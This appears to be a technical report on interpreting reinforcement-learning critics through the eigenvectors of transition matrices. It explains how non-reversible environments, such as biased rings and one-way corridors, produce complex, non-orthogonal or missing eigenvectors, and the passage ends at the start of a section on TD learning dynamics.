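# Non-reversible environments and the spectral interpretation of reinforcement learning agents

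## How are eigenvectors used to read what an agent has learned about its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. At each time step the agent is in some state (such as a square on a map or a position in a game), takes an action, receives a number as its reward and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. When the policy is fixed, the sequence of states is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Entry (i, j) of the transition matrix P is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, so every row sums to one.

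Many agents also contain a critic, the part that predicts how much reward will follow from a state. Its target is the value V(s), the expected sum of all rewards from state s onwards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the distant future counts. If the vector r lists the expected immediate reward in each state, then V = r + γPV, and therefore

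V = (I − γP)⁻¹r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

A few lines of code can solve this equation for a small problem. In a large problem, the agent knows neither P nor r, so the critic, usually a neural network, estimates V from experience by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a step from s to s′, training moves the prediction for s towards the reward just received plus γ times the prediction for s′. The network's earlier layers turn each state into a vector of numbers, called the state's features, and the last layer, which is typically linear, takes a weighted sum of them. If the rows of a matrix Φ are the feature vectors of all states, the critic's predictions are Φw, where w is the vector of weights.

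Each column of Φ assigns one number to every state, so it can be plotted as a heat map of the environment. A common way to interpret the agent is to compare these maps with the eigenvectors of P. This is the spectral reading of an agent, named after the spectrum, which is the set of a matrix's eigenvalues.

### Patterns that one step only rescales

Let f be any function that gives each state a number. Then Pf is the function whose value at state i is the average of f one step after leaving i. Pf usually has a different shape from f, but if f is an eigenvector, P only rescales it, so Pf = λf for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. After k steps, the eigenvector has been multiplied by λᵏ, so it fades slowly if λ is near 1 and almost immediately if λ is near 0. *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2022) explains that the constant function always has eigenvalue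 1, because the rows of P sum to one, and that no eigenvalue of a transition matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value.

A walker moves along a line of four states, stepping left or right with probability ½ each. A step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. The walk's transition matrix has four eigenvectors, each with arbitrary scale. The last column, used later, uses γ = 0.9.

| Eigenvalue λ | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | 1/(1 − γλ) |
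|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.707 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.707 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 | 0.61 |

The second row falls steadily from one end of the line to the other. A reader could put the states in order using only these four numbers. The third row separates the ends from the middle, and the fourth flips sign at every step.

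In another example, a walker moves through two rooms of three squares each, stepping to a random neighbouring square each time. Within a room, every square touches the other two, and a door joins square 3 of the first room to square 4 of the second. The slowest-decaying eigenvector after the constant one has λ ≈ 0.795 and takes the values 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1 on squares 1 to 6. Its sign shows which room a square is in. Its value changes by 0.41 between the door square and the other squares in the same room, but by 1.18 across the door, so the largest change between neighbouring squares marks the bottleneck.

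A theorem from spectral graph theory explains why this happens in general. For an undirected graph, let h be the smallest ratio of severed edges to edge-ends on the smaller side, over all ways of cutting the graph in two. A small h means a narrow bottleneck. The theorem bounds the gap 1 − λ of the slowest non-constant pattern between h²/2 and 2h. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007) use it to justify their method in *Proto-value Functions*. Here the best cut severs one edge and leaves seven edge-ends on each side, so h = 1/7, and the gap of 0.205 lies between 0.010 and 0.286. The bounds are loose, but they guarantee that a tight enough bottleneck produces a slow eigenvector.

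### Why a critic might contain these patterns

None of this yet concerns the agent's learning. The link runs through the value function. Suppose the eigenvectors f₁, …, fₙ suffice to build any function on the states, and write the reward as r = Σ αₖfₖ. Each power of P multiplies fₖ by another λₖ, so the series for V sums term by term:

V = Σ αₖ fₖ / (1 − γλₖ).

The value function is the reward with its slow patterns amplified. In the four-state line with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in state 4 and none elsewhere gives exact values of 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. The constant and the first non-constant eigenvector alone give 1.33, 2.01, 2.99 and 3.67, in the right order and with roughly the right slope. Slow eigenvectors are a good choice for a critic that has room for only a few features, whatever the reward.

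The leading eigenvectors do not approximate the value function well for every reward, as Mahadevan and Maggioni acknowledge. The size of a term depends on αₖ as well as on the amplification, and they cite an example by Marek Petrik in which the approximation does badly because the reward has no component along any of the leading eigenvectors. They call this case somewhat pathological and treat how often it occurs in practice as an empirical question. They also note that the value function can be far from smooth when γ is low. For γ = 0.5, the amplification factors in the four-state line range only from 0.74 to 2, so the slow patterns have little advantage.

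The critic's output is a weighted sum of the columns of Φ, so two networks whose columns are different mixtures of the same eigenvectors can represent exactly the same predictions. A heat map of a single feature therefore need not look like any single eigenvector, and it is more informative to compare the whole sets of functions that the columns can build. When the columns are linearly independent mixtures of an equal number of eigenvectors, this set is an invariant subspace, meaning a set of state functions, closed under linear combination, that P maps into itself. In the two-room example, the constant and the room-separating pattern together build such a subspace, which contains the information about rooms even if neither of two learned features shows it clearly. Whether TD learning drives features towards such a subspace is discussed later.

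### The successor representation has the same eigenvectors

The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ in the formula for V is called the successor representation (SR), which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Its entry (i, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i. Multiplying the SR by the reward vector gives the value function, so if the rewards change, the agent can compute the new values without relearning the SR. An agent can also estimate the SR by TD learning, replacing the reward with a signal that is 1 in state j and 0 in every other state.

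Its eigenvectors are those of P. If Pf = λf, then (I − γP)f = (1 − γλ)f, and multiplying both sides by the inverse gives

(I − γP)⁻¹f = f / (1 − γλ).

We can divide by 1 − γλ because |λ| ≤ 1 and γ < 1, so it is never zero. The converse also holds, so P and the SR have exactly the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ and 1/(1 − γλ) respectively. This is true for any transition matrix P.

P and the SR rank the patterns differently. Under P alone, the second and fourth patterns of the four-state line fade at the same rate because their eigenvalues, 0.707 and −0.707, have the same magnitude. The SR multiplies the second pattern by 2.75 but the fourth by only 0.61, because the fourth flips sign at each step and its contributions partly cancel when summed over time. Seabrook and Wiskott distinguish ordering by persistence, which uses |λ|, from ordering by smoothness, which runs from λ = 1 down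 to λ = −1. For real eigenvalues, the SR orders patterns by smoothness, which is the order required for the spectral reading.

### From basis functions to maps of the environment

In 2005, Sridhar Mahadevan proposed using the eigenvectors as general-purpose building blocks for value functions and named them proto-value functions. His fuller account with Maggioni includes a demonstration that later work repeats in many forms. The agent could enter 57 squares of a 100-square grid, which formed two rooms and a single doorway. A random walk of 50 episodes yielded 3,463 transitions. Mahadevan and Maggioni drew an undirected edge between any two states that had occurred in succession, then computed the 20 smoothest eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. For a graph with symmetric weight matrix W and a diagonal matrix D of its row sums, the normalised Laplacian is I − D^(−½)WD^(−½). Its eigenvectors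 are those of the random walk D⁻¹W rescaled by D^(½). Its eigenvalues are 1 − λ, where λ runs over the eigenvalues of the walk, so small Laplacian eigenvalues correspond to slow patterns.

The second eigenvector was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, and the third varied only within one room. About 20 eigenvectors for each action were enough for the agent to learn a nearly optimal route to the goal. The eigenvectors came from the transitions alone, not the reward, so they count as a description of the environment.

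*Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2014) applied the idea to neuroscience. It proposed that place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, encode the SR, and that grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which fire in a regular lattice across the floor, encode its eigenvectors. In a simulated enclosure with several rooms, the slowest non-constant eigenvector divided the space along a wall, with a steep transition at the doorway, and repeating the split inside each half recovered four rooms. In a hairpin maze, the slow eigenvectors were waves along the track, so they reflected walking distance rather than the straight-line distance between neighbouring corridors.

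Eigenoptions use eigenvectors to generate behaviour. An option is an action extended in time, defined by a policy and a rule for where it may start and when it stops. An eigenoption takes one eigenvector e and rewards the agent with e(s′) − e(s) for moving from s to s′, so the agent moves towards higher values of e until it reaches a local maximum. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) shows the result in a grid of four rooms. The first eigenvector after the constant one produces two options, one for each sign, which lead to diagonally opposite corners, the two states furthest apart. Options from later eigenvectors tend to be shorter. An agent that mixes such options into a random walk reaches distant states sooner than one that takes only single random steps.

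In *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) obtained eigenoptions from raw images by training a network to predict the SR and using its eigenvectors in place of the Laplacian's. They cite as an advantage that the SR, unlike the older construction, does not assume that every move has a return move. This is true of the SR as a matrix, but their proof that its eigenvectors match the proto-value functions is for a uniform random policy and writes the transition matrix as D⁻¹W. The algebra holds for any W, but the result is a proto-value function, with the smoothness and orthogonality that the name implies, only when W is symmetric. In a footnote, they observe that the SR may not be symmetric and suggest using its right eigenvectors in that case, which leaves open what those eigenvectors represent.

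In *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) plan routes in a space whose coordinates are Laplacian eigenvectors, using clusters of states as subgoals. Their method outperforms common model-free baselines on a set of goal-reaching tasks. It relies on an exact relation between eigenvectors and distance. Dividing each normalised eigenvector by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue gives coordinates in which the squared distance between two states is proportional to their commute time, the expected number of steps for a random walk to go from one to the other and back. In the four-state line, the commute time between the two ends is 24 steps, and the slowest non-constant eigenvector alone accounts for 23.3.

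### Reversibility and what it guarantees

All these results rest on one symmetry. A stationary distribution π is a set of probabilities that one step leaves unchanged. If the chain can get from every state to every other, π is unique and πᵢ is the long-run share of time spent in state i. The chain is reversible if

πᵢPᵢⱼ = πⱼPⱼᵢ for every pair of states i and j.

This condition is called detailed balance. The left side is the stationary flow of probability from i to j, and the right side is the flow from j to i. If the condition holds, the chain in its steady state is statistically the same run forwards or backwards.

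A chain can be reversible even if P is not symmetric. In the two-room example, the walker goes from square 1 to the door square 3 with probability ½ and returns with probability ⅓. But it spends 2/14 of its time in square 1 and 3/14 in square 3, so both flows equal 1/14. The flows balance in the same way in any random walk on an undirected graph. A reversible chain can also drift. Seabrook and Wiskott study a line of 100 states in which the walker steps right with probability 0.52 and left with probability 0.48. The walker spends most of its time near the right-hand end, yet the chain is reversible, because after crossing between two neighbouring states it must cross back before it can make the same crossing again. The eigenvectors are still waves along the line, with larger swings at the rarely visited left end.

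From detailed balance it takes a few lines to prove that the eigenvalues are real. Let Π be the diagonal matrix with the probabilities πᵢ on its diagonal, all of them positive, and define K = Π^(½)PΠ^(−½). Its entries are

Kᵢⱼ = √πᵢ Pᵢⱼ / √πⱼ.

Detailed balance allows the substitution Pᵢⱼ = πⱼPⱼᵢ/πᵢ, which gives

Kᵢⱼ = √πⱼ Pⱼᵢ / √πᵢ = Kⱼᵢ.

So K is symmetric. Every real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors y₁, …, yₙ. Setting fₖ = Π^(−½)yₖ gives Pfₖ = Π^(−½)Kyₖ = λₖfₖ, so P has the same real eigenvalues and also a full set of real eigenvectors. For two different ones,

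Σᵢ πᵢ fₖ(i) fₗ(i) = Σᵢ yₖ(i) yₗ(i) = 0.

The eigenvectors of P are thus orthogonal when each state is weighted by the share of time the chain spends there. Another eigenvector of the two-room chain is (1, 1, −4/3, −4/3, 1, 1). Its plain dot product with the constant vector is 4/3, but the product is 0 with the stationary weights. An interpreter who correlates features with eigenvectors without these weights will find overlap between patterns that are independent. Seabrook and Wiskott also prove the converse, that a chain with real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors orthogonal in this weighting must be reversible. A non-reversible chain must therefore lack at least one of these properties.

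Some of the spectral interpretation would still hold without reversibility. For every chain, the formula for V holds, and P and the SR have the same eigenvectors. The eigenvalue's magnitude |λ| still gives the rate at which a pattern fades.

The other readings depend more on reversibility. Identifying rooms by the signs of an eigenvector's entries, or position by their values, requires those entries to be real numbers. Expanding an arbitrary reward in eigenvectors requires enough of them to form a basis. Orthogonality lets an interpreter measure how much of a feature lies along one eigenvector without regard to the others, and it makes the truncated sum the best approximation that the retained eigenvectors allow. The link between slowness and smoothness also needs symmetry. In a reversible chain, the k slowest patterns, counted from λ = 1 down, are the k orthogonal functions that change least,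 in total squared difference, across a typical step. The bottleneck theorem and the commute-time formula are also statements about symmetric matrices.

The work on proto-value functions replaced the agent's own transition matrix, P, with a random walk on an undirected graph, which is always reversible. Mahadevan and Maggioni made this substitution because a policy's transition matrix is unknown, it changes as the policy improves, and its lack of symmetry can produce complex eigenvalues. Shehmar and colleagues likewise avoid using P directly, defining their Laplacian from the average of P and its transpose. A trained critic, however, learned from the transitions that its own policy produced, so its features should be compared with the eigenvectors of that policy's P, not those of a reversible substitute.

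## Which environments are non-reversible, and what happens to their eigenvectors?

The transition matrix of a trained policy is rarely reversible. Seabrook and Wiskott distinguish two ways a chain can be non-reversible. It may keep returning to all its states but circulate among them, so that more probability flows one way than the other between some pairs of states. Or it may contain transient states, which it eventually leaves for good. A transient state has stationary probability zero, so the weights that make eigenvectors orthogonal in the reversible case are zero there.

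### Where the asymmetry comes from

The simplest source of non-reversibility is a move that the agent cannot undo, such as dropping off a ledge or spending its only key. Such a move between states that the chain keeps visiting violates detailed balance, because the flow back is zero. The end of an episode has a similar effect. If the goal leads only to itself, all the states before it are transient. If the agent instead returns immediately to the start, the chain is recurrent, but the jump from goal to start usually has no reverse.

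Momentum is a less obvious source of non-reversibility. Many control tasks include velocity in the state. A cart at position x with velocity v moves from state (x, v) to (x + v, v). To return to x, it would need velocity −v, which would put it in a different state. The chain therefore has no transition from (x + v, v) back to (x, v), although the cart can travel along the track in both directions.

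A policy can also break detailed balance where the agent can undo every move. In a room of four squares, for example, A and D are opposite corners, and B and C each touch both of them. The goal is D. Both routes from A to D take two steps, but the agent picks the one through B with probability 0.9. From B or C it goes on to D with probability 0.9 and back to A with probability 0.1. From D it moves to B or C with equal probability. The stationary probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.45. The flow from A to B is 0.045 and the flow back is 0.027, so detailed balance fails. These flows differ only because the agent prefers one of two equally short routes.

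Finally, a transition matrix estimated from counts is slightly non-reversible even when the underlying process is reversible. Röhl, Weber and Fackeldey (2020), in *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes*, cite measurement error as a reason not to assume reversibility in real data.

Researchers working on Laplacian features nevertheless tend to assume that P is symmetric, which is a stronger condition than reversibility. In *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026) call this assumption customary and say that it excludes most cases of practical interest. They give a deterministic environment with a uniform random policy as an example that satisfies it. However, P is symmetric in such an environment only if every action has an opposite, which is not the case if the agent can fall off a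 ledge but can't climb back up.

### Testing for circulation

Kolmogorov's criterion can show that a chain is non-reversible without using the stationary distribution. A recurrent chain is reversible if and only if, for every closed path, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions. In the four-square room, the product for the path A→B→D→C→A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0405. The product for the reverse path is 0.0045, so the chain is non-reversible.

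A walk that drifts in one direction can still be reversible. The drifting line of the previous section meets the criterion because any closed path on a line crosses each gap equally often in both directions, so the two products contain the same factors. The same argument covers any layout without loops, such as a branching system of tunnels, as long as every move has a return move. The argument fails if the two ends of the line join, because the walker can then return to its starting point without retracing its steps.

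The biased ring is the first of two examples used in the rest of the report. It has n states in a circle, with probability p of a clockwise step and 1 − p of an anticlockwise one. The product of the transition probabilities over one lap is pⁿ clockwise and (1 − p)ⁿ anticlockwise, so the ring is reversible only at p = ½.

One measure of how far a chain is from reversible is the cycle affinity of a loop, which is the sum of ln(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ) over its steps. *Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators* (Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito, 2026) points out that detailed balance holds exactly when every loop has zero affinity, and that the affinity does not depend on the stationary distribution. The affinity is n ln(p/(1 − p)) for the ring and ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the loop in the four-square room.

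Unlike a loop's affinity, the net probability flow between two states, πᵢPᵢⱼ − πⱼPⱼᵢ, depends on how often the agent visits them. It equals (2p − 1)/n on every edge of the ring and 0.018 on every edge of the room. A single one-way step makes a loop's affinity infinite, but if the agent takes that loop only once in a million steps, the net flow around it is tiny. A critic learns mostly from common transitions, so net flow is usually more relevant to interpreting it.

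*Computing Stationary Distribution via Dirichlet-Energy Minimization by Coordinate Descent* (2026) splits P into a reversible part and a remainder. The reversible part is the average of P and its time reversal. The remainder has rows that sum to zero, and multiplying each row i by πᵢ gives half the net flows.

### Complex eigenvalues on the biased ring

Number the states clockwise from 0 to n − 1. One step turns a function f into

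(Pf)(j) = p f(j + 1) + (1 − p) f(j − 1).

Now try the Fourier wave fₖ(j) = e^(iθj), where i is the imaginary unit, θ = 2πk/n and k is a whole number from 0 to n − 1. A clockwise move multiplies the wave by e^(iθ) and an anticlockwise one by e^(−iθ). Hence

Pfₖ = [p e^(iθ) + (1 − p) e^(−iθ)] fₖ = [cos(2πk/n) + i(2p − 1) sin(2πk/n)] fₖ.

The bracket is the eigenvalue, and fₖ is its eigenvector whatever the value of p. With eight states the eigenvalues are as follows.

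| k | λ at p = 0.5 | λ at p = 0.9 | Magnitude at p = 0.9 | Rotation per step at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 1 and 7 | 0.707 | 0.707 ± 0.566i | 0.906 | 38.7° |
| 2 and 6 | 0 | ± 0.8i | 0.8 | 90° |
| 3 and 5 | −0.707 | −0.707 ± 0.566i | 0.906 | 141.3° |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 180° |

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix always come in conjugate pairs, since taking the complex conjugate of both sides of Pf = λf gives a second solution. To see what a pair does to real functions, write λ = a + bi and split its eigenvector into a cosine wave c and a sine wave s, so that f = c + is. Comparing real and imaginary parts of Pf = λf gives

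Pc = ac − bs and Ps = bc + as.

So P maps the plane of all real combinations of c and s into itself. It shrinks every function in the plane by a factor of |λ| and rotates it by the angle φ of λ. On the ring, this rotation shifts the wave, and cos(θj) becomes |λ| cos(θj + φ). For k = 1 and p = 0.9, the peak moves 0.86 of a state per step. It moves anticlockwise, against the drift, because the new value at j comes mostly from the state clockwise of it.

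A complex eigenvalue pair determines such a plane, which is an invariant subspace in the sense of the previous section, but no particular real function in it. Every real function in the plane turns, so none is an eigenvector. Multiplying the complex eigenvector by e^(iα) gives an equally valid eigenvector, whose real part is the same wave with its peak somewhere else. Numerical software returns whichever version its scaling convention selects, so a bright spot at state 3 in a heat map of the real part is no evidence that state 3 is special.

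The unbiased ring has a similar freedom for a different reason. Its two eigenvalues coincide, so every wave in the plane is an eigenvector. A small irregularity in the environment would normally separate the eigenvalues and fix two real directions. But a complex pair of eigenvalues well away from the real axis stays complex under small irregularities, so its ambiguity remains.

The ring's transition matrix P still has n orthogonal eigenvectors, so it is normal, and its complex eigenvalues are the only complication. *Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (Yu, Behrens and Burgess, 2020) makes use of these complex eigenvalues for moves that have the same effect everywhere, such as "north" on a grid whose edges wrap around. All such moves share one set of Fourier eigenvectors, and changing direction or speed only multiplies each eigenvalue by a phase, so an agent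 can predict the effects of many actions with a single set of patterns.

Rings with p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have identical eigenvectors, so an interpreter can't learn anything about drift from the eigenvectors alone. The list of eigenvalues is enough to determine the strength of the drift but not its direction, because the rings with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 are time reversals of each other and have the same list. To tell these two rings apart, an interpreter must know which eigenvalue in a conjugate pair belongs to the clockwise-winding eigenvector.

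Drift also changes how long patterns last. In the unbiased eight-state ring, the k = 1 wave loses 29% of its height per step, but at p = 0.9 it loses 9%. *Thermodynamic Bound on the Asymmetry of Cross-Correlations* (2023) measures the coherence of a rotation by its decay time divided by its period. At p = 0.9, the wave takes 10.1 steps to fall to 1/e of its height and 9.3 steps to turn once, so it completes about one turn before decaying that far. With 100 states, it completes about eleven.

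A wave that lasts longer does not necessarily have greater weight in the successor representation (SR). With γ = 0.9, the SR multiplies the k = 1 wave by 2.75 in the unbiased ring, but by a complex number of magnitude 1.60 in the biased ring, because contributions from different phases partly cancel. The ranking by persistence also works for complex eigenvalues, as Seabrook and Wiskott note, but how to generalise smoothness is still a research question.

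### What an imaginary part implies about loops

The ring's eigenvalues lie on an ellipse of half-width 1 and half-height 2p − 1. *Affinity-dependent bound on the spectrum of stochastic matrices* (Uhl and Seifert, 2019) used this shape to conjecture a general bound for continuous-time chains, with the biased ring as the extreme case. Kolchinsky and colleagues have now proved the conjecture. For transition matrices, their result implies that every eigenvalue lies on or inside an ellipse whose half-height is the largest value of tanh(F/2m) over all loops in the chain, where F is a loop's affinity and m ≥ 3 is its number of steps. For the ring, this half-height is exactly 2p − 1.

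If P has an eigenvalue with imaginary part 0.5, the bound implies that some loop has F/m ≥ ln 3, though we can't tell from the eigenvalue where that loop is. The geometric mean of the forward-to-backward probability ratios of the loop's steps is then at least 3.

Real environments are not uniform rings, but some of these results still hold when the transition probabilities vary from state to state. Kolchinsky and colleagues define an eigenvector's winding number as the number of full turns its complex phase makes around the loop. They prove that, in a single ring, ranking the eigenvalues by real part determines each eigenvector's winding number. If the slowest non-constant eigenvector is complex, its phase makes exactly one turn. *Kinetic heterogeneity tightens thermodynamic bounds on spectra of Markov cycles* (2026) shows that uneven steps can slow the rotation, because the slow steps hold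 back the phase. In chains with several loops, winding numbers are not simply related to rank, so one cannot assume that the slowest complex pair traces the largest circuit.

A chain can have real eigenvalues and still be non-reversible, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) states explicitly. One of Seabrook and Wiskott's examples is a non-reversible chain of four states with eigenvalues 1, 0.555, 0.5 and 0.045. It has a full set of real eigenvectors, but two of them are too similar for the usual spectral reading. The eigenvectors for 0.555 and 0.5 are (1, −0.11, −0.11, −1.02) and (1, 0, −0.25, −1). Their correlation, weighted by the stationary distribution, is 0.99, so a feature that resembles one of them resembles the other about as much. In a reversible chain, the correlation would be 0.

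### Missing eigenvectors in the one-way corridor

Eigenvectors can lean towards each other until they coincide. The second running example, the one-way corridor, isolates this case. It has n states in a line, each leading to the next, and the last leads to itself. One step shifts every function along by one place:

(Pf)(j) = f(j + 1) for j < n, and (Pf)(n) = f(n).

Suppose Pf = λf. If λ = 0, f must be zero everywhere except in state 1. If λ is not zero, the last equation requires either f(n) = 0 or λ = 1. If f(n) = 0, working backwards shows that f is zero everywhere. If λ = 1, f is constant. The corridor therefore has only two independent eigenvectors, the constant and the indicator of the first state. P is upper triangular with diagonal 0, 0, …, 0, 1, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs n − 1 times. It has only one independent eigenvector, where a diagonalisable matrix would have n − 1, so P is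 defective for n ≥ 3.

A corridor of five states and one of five thousand have the same two eigenvectors. These eigenvectors do not determine the corridor's length or the order of the states after the first. The corridor's value function is also not a linear combination of them. With five states, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step in the last state, the values are 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, whereas any linear combination of the two eigenvectors is equal in states 2 to 5.

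Eigenvalues are also a poor guide to how long patterns last here. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 vanishes after one step, but other patterns built from the same eigenvalue can last longer. In the five-state corridor, the indicator of state 4 becomes the indicator of state 3, then of 2, then of 1, keeping its full height until it vanishes at the fourth step. LibreTexts' *The Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Stochastic Matrices* gives the general rule that where eigenvectors are missing, the decay of Pᵏ can include a polynomial in k as well as powers of λ. Eigenvalues of magnitude 1 always have a full set of eigenvectors, so the problem affects only patterns that fade.

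Greedy policies in deterministic environments produce the same structure as the corridor. Each state has a single successor, so Pf = 0 requires f to be zero on every state that has a predecessor. The eigenvectors for λ = 0 can therefore be non-zero only on states that the agent never enters. Suppose an agent in an empty 10 × 10 grid always goes right until it reaches the wall, then up to a goal in the corner, where it stays. Only the ten squares in the left-hand column have no predecessor, so P has eleven independent eigenvectors, ten that mark those squares and the constant, and none of them describes the route.

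A transition matrix can also be defective without one-way moves. The four-square room has eigenvalues 1, −1, 0 and 0, all real, but the repeated eigenvalue 0 has only one eigenvector up to scale, (9, 0, 0, −1). This happens because the agent moves on from B and C with the same probabilities, but chooses between B and C with different probabilities at A than at D.

### Left and right eigenvectors

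The eigenvectors so far are all right eigenvectors, which satisfy Pf = λf and describe how expectations change. A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀP = λℓᵀ and describes how probability moves. The stationary distribution π is the left eigenvector for λ = 1. In a reversible chain the distinction hardly matters, because multiplying each entry of a right eigenvector by πᵢ gives a left one. In a non-reversible chain, the left and right eigenvectors can be large at quite different states.

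In the corridor, the right eigenvector for λ = 0 is concentrated on the first state, and the left eigenvector is concentrated at the opposite end. The left eigenvector is (0, …, 0, 1, −1) because an agent in state n − 1 and an agent in state n are in the same place one step later.

A critic estimates expected reward as a function of the state, so its features should be compared with right eigenvectors. Left eigenvectors are still needed to measure how much of each right eigenvector a function contains. For a diagonalisable P with distinct eigenvalues, the coefficient of the right eigenvector fₖ in a reward r is ℓₖᵀr/ℓₖᵀfₖ, where ℓₖ is the corresponding left eigenvector. In the corridor with three or more states, the left and right eigenvectors for λ = 0 are orthogonal, so the denominator is zero and the coefficient does not exist. When they are only nearly orthogonal, the coefficients can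 be very large while their terms nearly cancel, so a large coefficient no longer indicates that the eigenvector matters.

### How estimation noise moves eigenvalues

The eigenvector condition number summarises this danger. Let F be a matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of P, and let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which a matrix M can lengthen a vector. The condition number is

κ = ‖F‖ ‖F⁻¹‖,

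with the columns scaled to make it as small as possible. It is 1 when the eigenvectors are orthogonal, grows as they become nearly dependent, and is infinite for a defective matrix.

An interpreter usually has an estimate P + E, where E is the estimation error. Friedrich Bauer and Charles Fike proved in 1960 that every eigenvalue μ of the estimate satisfies

|μ − λ| ≤ κ‖E‖ for at least one eigenvalue λ of P.

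To prove this, suppose μ is an eigenvalue of the estimate P + E but not of P, and let v be its eigenvector. Then (μI − P)v = Ev, so v = (μI − P)⁻¹Ev. Let d be the distance from μ to the nearest eigenvalue of P. Since P = FΛF⁻¹, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, (μI − P)⁻¹ can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most κ/d. Multiplying v by E and then by this inverse gives v again, so κ‖E‖/d must be at least 1, which means d is at most κ‖E‖.

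For the biased ring, κ = 1 at every p, so an error of size 0.01 moves no eigenvalue by more than 0.01. The corridor is at the other extreme. Give an eleven-state corridor one chance in a thousand per step of resetting from the last state to the first. Its characteristic equation becomes

(λ − 1)[λ¹⁰ + 0.001(λ⁹ + λ⁸ + … + 1)] = 0.

The ten eigenvalues that used to be 0 now have a product of 0.001, so their magnitudes have a geometric mean of 0.50. An agent might not notice the change in hundreds of steps, but it has moved these eigenvalues halfway to the unit circle. If the reset is certain, the corridor becomes a ring with p = 1, which has eleven orthogonal Fourier eigenvectors instead of two eigenvectors.

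A reversible chain can still have a large condition number. Consider a walker on a line that steps right with probability p and left otherwise, staying put when it hits a wall. This chain is reversible for every p strictly between 0 and 1, and at p = 1 it becomes the one-way corridor. Its eigenvalues other than 1 are 2√(p(1 − p)) cos(πk/n) for k = 1 to n − 1, and they all shrink to 0 as p approaches 1. For a reversible chain, κ is at most the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest stationary probabilities. With eleven states and p = 0.9, this bound is 9⁵ = 59,049. The eigenvectors are still orthogonal under the stationary weights, but those weights vary so much along the line that this orthogonality is of little use when errors in all states count equally.

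Seabrook and Wiskott cite the theorem that every matrix has diagonalisable matrices arbitrarily close to it, so a small perturbation can always supply the eigenvectors a defective matrix lacks. This is a weaker reason to treat defective matrices as exceptional when the dynamics are deterministic, because estimates of transitions that occur with probability 1 contain no noise to perturb the matrix. When the dynamics are stochastic, the perturbation determines the new eigenvectors.

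In the four-square room, for example, if the estimated probability of going from C back to A is 0.1 + δ instead of 0.1, the two zero eigenvalues become the solutions of λ² = −0.4δ. After 900 visits to C, the standard error of the estimate is 0.01. An error of +0.01 gives the imaginary pair ±0.063i, while −0.01 gives the real pair ±0.063, so whether the chain appears to rotate depends on chance. The matrix now has four eigenvectors, but in the imaginary case the two new ones point in nearly the same direction (their overlap is 0.97, where 1 means identical).

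### Which class the standard results assume

Transition matrices thus fall into the classes in the table. The second, third and fourth classes each contain the one above, and the last row holds all other matrices.

| Class | Eigenvalues | Eigenvectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Real | Full set, orthogonal | Unbiased line |
| Reversible | Real | Full set, orthogonal under stationary weights | Two rooms, drifting line |
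| Diagonalisable with real eigenvalues | Real | Full set, possibly almost parallel | Seabrook and Wiskott's four-state chain |
| Diagonalisable | Real or complex | Full set, possibly complex | Biased ring |
| Defective | Real or complex | Too few | One-way corridor, four-square room |

Normality neither implies reversibility nor follows from it. The biased ring has a normal transition matrix, but its complex eigenvalues show that it is not reversible, while a reversible chain with a non-uniform stationary distribution need not have a normal transition matrix.

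The standard spectral results apply to the first two rows. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), for example, relies on the commute-time relation from the previous section, which requires the state graph's adjacency matrix to be symmetric. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) identifies reliance on reversible dynamics as a limitation of eigenvector methods in general.

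Röhl and colleagues list three obstacles to using eigenvectors outside those rows: the eigenvectors may be real but non-orthogonal, complex, or missing. An interpreter can rarely tell from the layout alone which obstacle to expect. According to Seabrook and Wiskott, it is not fully understood how far a non-reversible chain's transition structure determines whether its matrix is diagonalisable or its eigenvalues are real.

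## What features does TD learning produce when eigenvalues are complex?

A critic with enough features can represent the whole plane of functions associated with a complex pair of eigenvalues. If it is one feature short, it can represent only one direction in that plane, and the transition matrix P maps that direction to a different one. The result then depends on how the features and weights change together during training.

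### The joint update of features and weights

Theorists usually study a critic that predicts the values of several reward functions at once. The columns of a matrix G list these rewards, the weights form a matrix W with one column per reward, and the predictions are ΦW. Averaged over transitions, the TD error is the target minus the prediction:

B = G + γPΦW − ΦW.

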